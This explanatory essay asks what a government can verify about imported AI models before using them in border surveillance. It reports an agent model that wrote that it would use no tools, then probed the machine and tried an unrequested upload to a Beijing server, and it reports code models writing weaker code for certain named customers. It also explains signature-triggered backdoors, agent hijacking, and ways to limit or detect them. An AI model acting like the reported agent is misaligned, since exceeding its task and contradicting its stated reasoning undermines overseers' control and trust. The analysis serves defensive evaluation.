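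A zero-knowledge proof can instead accompany each answer and show that the certified weights produced it. Xia and colleagues list one system that needs just under 15 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a queue at the border. Attestable, a commercial system, has a reported speed of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. Such a proof would also expose a tampered chip that changed the answer, because the mathematics does not depend on the hardware. But it would not expose a backdoor in the certified weights, because those weights also produce the triggered answers.

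## What can a state vouch for before it builds a security system on a foreign model?

No government appears to certify that an imported model is free of backdoors. Official evaluators measure how capable a model is, what it costs, how easily outsiders can manipulate it and how closely its answers match its home government's positions. The ministry could truthfully sign some narrower guarantees, and it could design the border system so that a backdoor would do less damage.

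### What official evaluators test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, publishes evaluations of Chinese models. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading US models. On seven benchmarks, the model cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than a similar US model.

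The report mentions no test for backdoors. Its cybersecurity benchmark measures how well the model solves hacking challenges, not whether anyone has tampered with it.

The report shows why a buyer needs its own tests even for accuracy. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 to be about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but it performed like a US model released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public.

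Some evaluations test security as well as capability. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models trailed US models in security, performance and cost. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found, for example, that they were more vulnerable than leading US models to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. An attacker doesn't need a backdoor key to do this.

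CAISI also tests for censorship, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Although nobody had tried to hide this behaviour, an inspector who tested only in Spanish would have missed most of it.

When the US Commerce Department announced CAISI in June 2025, it listed assessing possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems among the centre's tasks. CAISI also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so it may have looked for backdoors without publishing the results, but those results would not help an adopting state that never sees them.

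### What the rules require

Rules on AI differ in what they regulate, but none of the examples here requires proof that a model has no backdoor.

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion, among other things. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the rules exempt uses that don't serve the public in mainland China. So they apparently wouldn't cover a police force's internal system.

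The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, including many used in policing and border control, to have appropriate protection against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. A supplier can comply by taking reasonable precautions, without having to show that they worked.

Since 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras to submit their source code to approved laboratories. A similar rule for face matchers would give the inspector white-box access. The inspector could then find a signature verifier attached as ordinary code, but the 2022 proofs show that white-box access is not enough in general to detect a backdoor.

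The United States has also restricted models by origin. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Agencies can apply an origin rule without a technical inspection, but they have to know where a model came from.

### Weaker code for some customers

Two cases from October 2026 show how hard it is to tell a planted backdoor from something a model picked up in training. The first concerns Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes an experiment in which the AI company Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build a web service where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo changed only the phrase describing the customer from one request to the next.

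Hirundo had the model build 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones, such as a football fan club. It then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits. In a smaller test, Hirundo also told the model to write secure code and had it build 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers.

| Problem | Customer | Comparison | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
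| At least one attack succeeds | US defence contractor, 70% | Chinese defence contractor, 59% | 19% |
| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group, nearly half | Neutral, a little over a third | 28% |
| At least one attack succeeds, despite the security instruction | US defence contractor, 74% | Neutral, 59% | 27% |

If all 190 apps in each group counted, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about one time in 40. But Hirundo had picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the result may not be typical. No outside group had replicated *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* by 1 November.

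Earlier studies point the same way. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. Its technical appendix describes a similar design that kept the task the same and changed only the customer. According to Luria, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 per cent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, against 19 per cent otherwise.

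Someone at Alibaba may have trained the model to do this, but training that teaches a model to avoid or disparage certain groups could also make it work less carefully for them without anyone intending it. Hirundo's own study cannot establish whether anyone acted on purpose.

Hirundo says it proved that the weakness is in the weights, which was hardly in doubt because it ran the model itself and changed only the prompt. The more informative result is that all three gaps lost statistical significance after Hirundo trained the model to drop its political bias, which suggests that the gaps and the bias are connected. But in another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer, so part of the effect may come from the words "defence contractor". Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells this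 kind of modification.

This would be a weak backdoor. It makes an exploitable app only 11 percentage points more likely, and Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the model failed more than half the time even in the best case. Anyone using code the model writes would need other checks, no matter who the customer was.

An inspector can test for this kind of trigger because it is easy to guess. The ministry could request the same app under its own name and under a neutral one. It would need about 290 apps for each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 11-point gap. This method would not work for a trigger that depends on a secret key, because the inspector could not feasibly guess the key.

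### An attempted upload to Beijing

The other case comes from Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, which reports that another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing with a single command. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, including to governments.

Cohere was running the model as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts. The task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, sets out what the model did instead:

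1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the machine's network settings.
4. It tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing.

Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

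Cohere says the behaviour occurs in fewer than one call in 100,000. A service that runs 10 million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls each week.

Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and let it write the rest, hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 per cent of completions, the model tried to reach the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Small changes to the opening text had large effects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that adding an option to save a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4 to 92 per cent.

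The security company Check Point then replayed the incident, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). In a related test, swapping the names of two download tools in an earlier command changed how often the model then used the network.

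A backdoor with one built-in address should have produced that address repeatedly, so the replays are evidence against that explanation. They don't measure how often the model attempts an upload that nobody asked for, because both experiments began after the model had started to call a tool. Measuring that rate would require running the original task from the beginning. By the Rule of 3, it would take about 300,000 independent runs without an upload to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

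There are two main explanations. Alibaba may have trained the model in test environments connected to its own cloud, where uploading files to such addresses was routine, and the model occasionally repeats that behaviour. Or somebody may have deliberately built the model to send data there. Cohere says it can't tell which is right. Most of the researchers in press reports favour the training explanation, and an upload containing only a test string would make little sense as espionage. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that the company's own models had also developed odd behaviours in training.

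Critics found other gaps in the evidence. Cohere published only one full record of an unprompted attempt, and nobody had run other companies' models in the same environment for comparison. A reporter who later looked for the storage address found nothing there. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that many developers also objected that Cohere competes with Alibaba.

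The ministry can decide what the model may do without settling the argument. Wes concludes that the evidence shows an unsafe action but not a backdoor, and that this is enough to deny the model broad authority to act on its own. An accusation against Alibaba would need much stronger evidence.

### A model's ancestry

Buying from a friendly country may not solve the ministry's problem, because the supplier may have built its model on someone else's. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco, which found that a country label can hide which earlier models a product depends on and what behaviour it inherited from them.

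Such dependence is common. Luria gives examples of Western products built on Chinese models. Cursor's coding model and a legal model from Harvey are based on Moonshot's Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' own model is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. An agency that removed every product with a Chinese name could still be running many of these derivatives.

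Fine-tuning removes some backdoors but leaves others almost untouched, so a fine-tuned model may still contain a backdoor from the original. The ministry should therefore ask the supplier which model it started from, and which model that one was based on. It can partly check the answers. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model whose weights closely resemble Qwen's probably came from Qwen. This check fails if the supplier trained a new model on Qwen's outputs instead of starting from its weights. The new model might pick up some of Qwen's behavior, but it would be unlikely to pick up a cryptographic backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the training examples.

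### Four certificates the ministry could issue

The ministry could issue four kinds of certificate for the face matcher at the border. Each guarantees something real, but none rules out a backdoor.

| Certificate | What it needs | What it proves | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tested inputs | Labelled photographs that the supplier has never seen, taken in conditions like those at the gate | An upper limit on errors for similar travellers | Any backdoor that the test photographs don't trigger, including the signature backdoor |
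| No known backdoor type found | The weights, and scanners with measured detection and false-alarm rates | The model passed these scanners on this date | White-box undetectable backdoors in the networks the proofs cover, and any backdoor the supplier has tuned against public scanners |
| Training verified | The data, the program, random numbers the supplier didn't control, and a check of every step | These weights came from this program and this data | Poisoned data, a malicious program or a backdoored starting model |
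| Harm bounded by system design | Control of everything around the model, and tests that assume the model is hostile | A limit on what a triggered model can do | Any harmful output that the rest of the system accepts as normal |

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that a backdoor was learned through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of the desired replies. A certificate based on their scanner should state that assumption. The small network in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* would also have earned a certificate, because it passed all six of the researchers' tests despite containing a backdoor.

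Only the fourth certificate doesn't depend on the model's weights. To test it, the ministry can replace the model with a program that gives the worst possible answers and see how much damage the rest of the system fails to prevent. For instance, a replacement that never raises an alarm would show whether anything else stops a listed traveller.

This approach works well against harmful actions. A coding agent with no network connection can't upload files, whatever its weights contain. The approach works badly against harmful omissions, such as a missed alarm, because no alarm sounds for an ordinary traveller either. Network controls also do nothing about flaws in the code a model writes, since those flaws remain in the finished program when it is used elsewhere.

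### Controlling the inputs

Many backdoors work only if the attacker has exact control over the input, and the ministry can prevent that. If it photographs travellers at the gate with its own camera instead of accepting uploads, nobody outside can write a digital signature into the pixels. If it has to accept uploads, it can resize and recompress each file before the model receives it, which changes the lowest-order bits and destroys any signature hidden in them.

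These two steps do not stop every trigger. A person's own face survives both, as does a pair of sunglasses unless officers ask the traveller to remove them. Some faint patterns spread across a whole picture might also survive compression, and a supplier who expects compression could design a pattern to survive it.

Someone who works for the ministry or services its cameras could also bypass the recompression by inserting a prepared file after it. The ministry would therefore have to protect the whole path from the camera to the model.

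### Comparing independent models

The ministry could run two face matchers from different suppliers and raise an alarm if either finds a match. Suppose each misses 1 in 100 listed travellers and wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 others. A listed traveller with a trigger for one model would still have a 99 per cent chance of being caught by the other. But with 50,000 travellers a day, false alarms would rise from about 50 to nearly 100 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

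Passport checks need the opposite rule, because the danger there is a backdoor that makes two people look like the same person. The gate should open only if both models agree that the traveller matches the passport. This will send a larger number of honest travellers to an officer.

This depends on the suppliers being independent. Suppose the ministry gives each of the two models a 5 per cent chance of having a backdoor. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both have one is 0.25 per cent. If both suppliers answer to the same foreign government, or both built on the same original model, it could be as high as 5 per cent. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence of independence unless the ministry has checked what each model was built on.

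Comparing the outputs of language models is harder, because two accurate summaries of the same file will differ. Narrower questions make it easier. For example, two models can each list the names, dates and criminal convictions in a visa file, and an official can check any item that appears on only one list.

### Human review

Human review helps only in cases the reviewer sees. Officers at the gate normally check only travellers who set off an alarm, so they would catch many false matches but never see travellers the model let through. To find missed matches, they would have to review a random sample of travellers who set off no alarm. An officer cannot compare each of those faces with a watchlist of thousands, so the ministry would probably need a different model to suggest candidates.

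People also make mistakes with unfamiliar faces. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, passport officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. And an officer who has watched a system give thousands of correct answers may stop looking carefully.

Reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking its actions. The Qwen agent had ruled out using any tools in its reasoning just before it tried the upload. Cohere advises security teams not to treat a model's written reasoning as a safeguard, and Cornelißen recommends checking the commands themselves.

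### Traces in the logs

Logs give the ministry a second chance, because a trigger that escaped notice at the time may show up later. How much they reveal depends on the backdoor:

- **A fixed pattern or key.** The same addition recurs in every triggered input, so comparing stored records can expose it, as with the pancake key.
- **Marks in a text.** The same unusual pair of tags would appear in files from people with no connection to one another. A search for strings that recur in this way could find them, although honest files share many strings too, such as those that word processors insert.
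- **A digital signature.** There is no fixed pattern to search for, but anyone who later finds the verifier in the weights can run it on every stored photograph. At 10,000 checks a second, a log of 100 million photographs would take less than three hours, and it would show exactly which files carried a valid signature.
- **A person's own face.** Nothing has been added, so only another face matcher, or a person, can find the missed match.

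The ministry would have to store each file exactly as it arrived, even if it gave the model a recompressed copy. It could then run the old photographs through a new model from another supplier and look at travellers whom only the new model matched. Some of these discrepancies would be ordinary errors by one model or the other. Several misses that benefited the same smuggling network would be harder to explain as ordinary errors.

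Logs should also include actions the system blocked. Cornelißen notes that the Qwen incident was discovered only because Cohere could see the blocked call.

However, a trigger can be found in a log only after someone has used it, and there will be little to find if the supplier sells very few triggers. Storing everyone's photographs for years also puts the privacy of millions of innocent travellers at risk and creates a valuable target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

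### Why surveillance systems are badly placed

Controlling a model's inputs is easiest when its user also supplies them. A ministry that translates its own letters chooses what goes into the model, so an outsider has few chances to insert a trigger. In policing and surveillance, the people being watched supply the faces, messages and documents. Those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to buy a trigger, and the state cannot exclude their inputs without defeating the system's purpose.

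The ministry also rarely learns the right answer. A factory that uses a model to inspect parts will hear from customers if faulty ones get through, but if the border system misses a listed traveller, nobody may ever find out. This makes it hard to notice a backdoor from its results and to collect the labelled examples that some defences need.

A backdoor could also be used against innocent people. A supplier, or the government behind it, could make the system match a chosen journalist or political opponent to someone on the watchlist. An officer who compared the two photographs might spot the error, but an automatic system could refuse the person entry or pass the false match to other agencies. The person would probably not know which model was used in the decision or be able to examine it.

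Secrecy makes both dangers worse. Outside researchers exposed the problems in both Qwen models because they could download the weights and publish their findings. Few governments would allow that with a working surveillance system. The four certificates also don't cover whether the surveillance is lawful or justified, since a model with no backdoor can still help a government persecute people.

### Accept the risk, restrict the use or train at home

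The main argument for accepting the risk is that foreign models are good and cheap. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that price draws many US developers to Chinese models. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has called open-source AI Europe's route to independence, because a state that holds the weights does not rely on a supplier's servers. His company benefits if Europe agrees. Holding the weights protects a state from being cut off, but not from a backdoor in the weights.

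Accepting the risk of a backdoor makes most sense where a triggered answer would do little harm and somebody would soon notice it. It makes less sense for a border watchlist, where a triggered answer would do significant harm and go unnoticed for some time.

Restriction can mean banning certain suppliers or limiting what any model may do. The order against DeepSeek bans a supplier. Cohere recommends limiting models, advising companies to block agents from the internet by default and to treat weights they did not build like unsigned software. Zhang says he is not asking for full regulation of open models. The ministry could restrict the imported model to suggesting extra checks, while officers and an independent matcher decide who passes. The ministry would then lose much of the staff savings that made the model attractive.

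Supporters of training models domestically include companies that would be paid to do it. Cohere, for example, promotes its models to governments as sovereign and auditable. In the announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He was arguing for American AI, which is foreign to every other country.

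Many states could probably train their own face matcher, but a large language model could cost them millions of dollars in computing alone and still be weaker than the imported one. Training a model domestically removes the foreign supplier only if the ministry starts from random weights. If its engineers fine-tune a downloaded model to save time, they must still trust whoever trained it.
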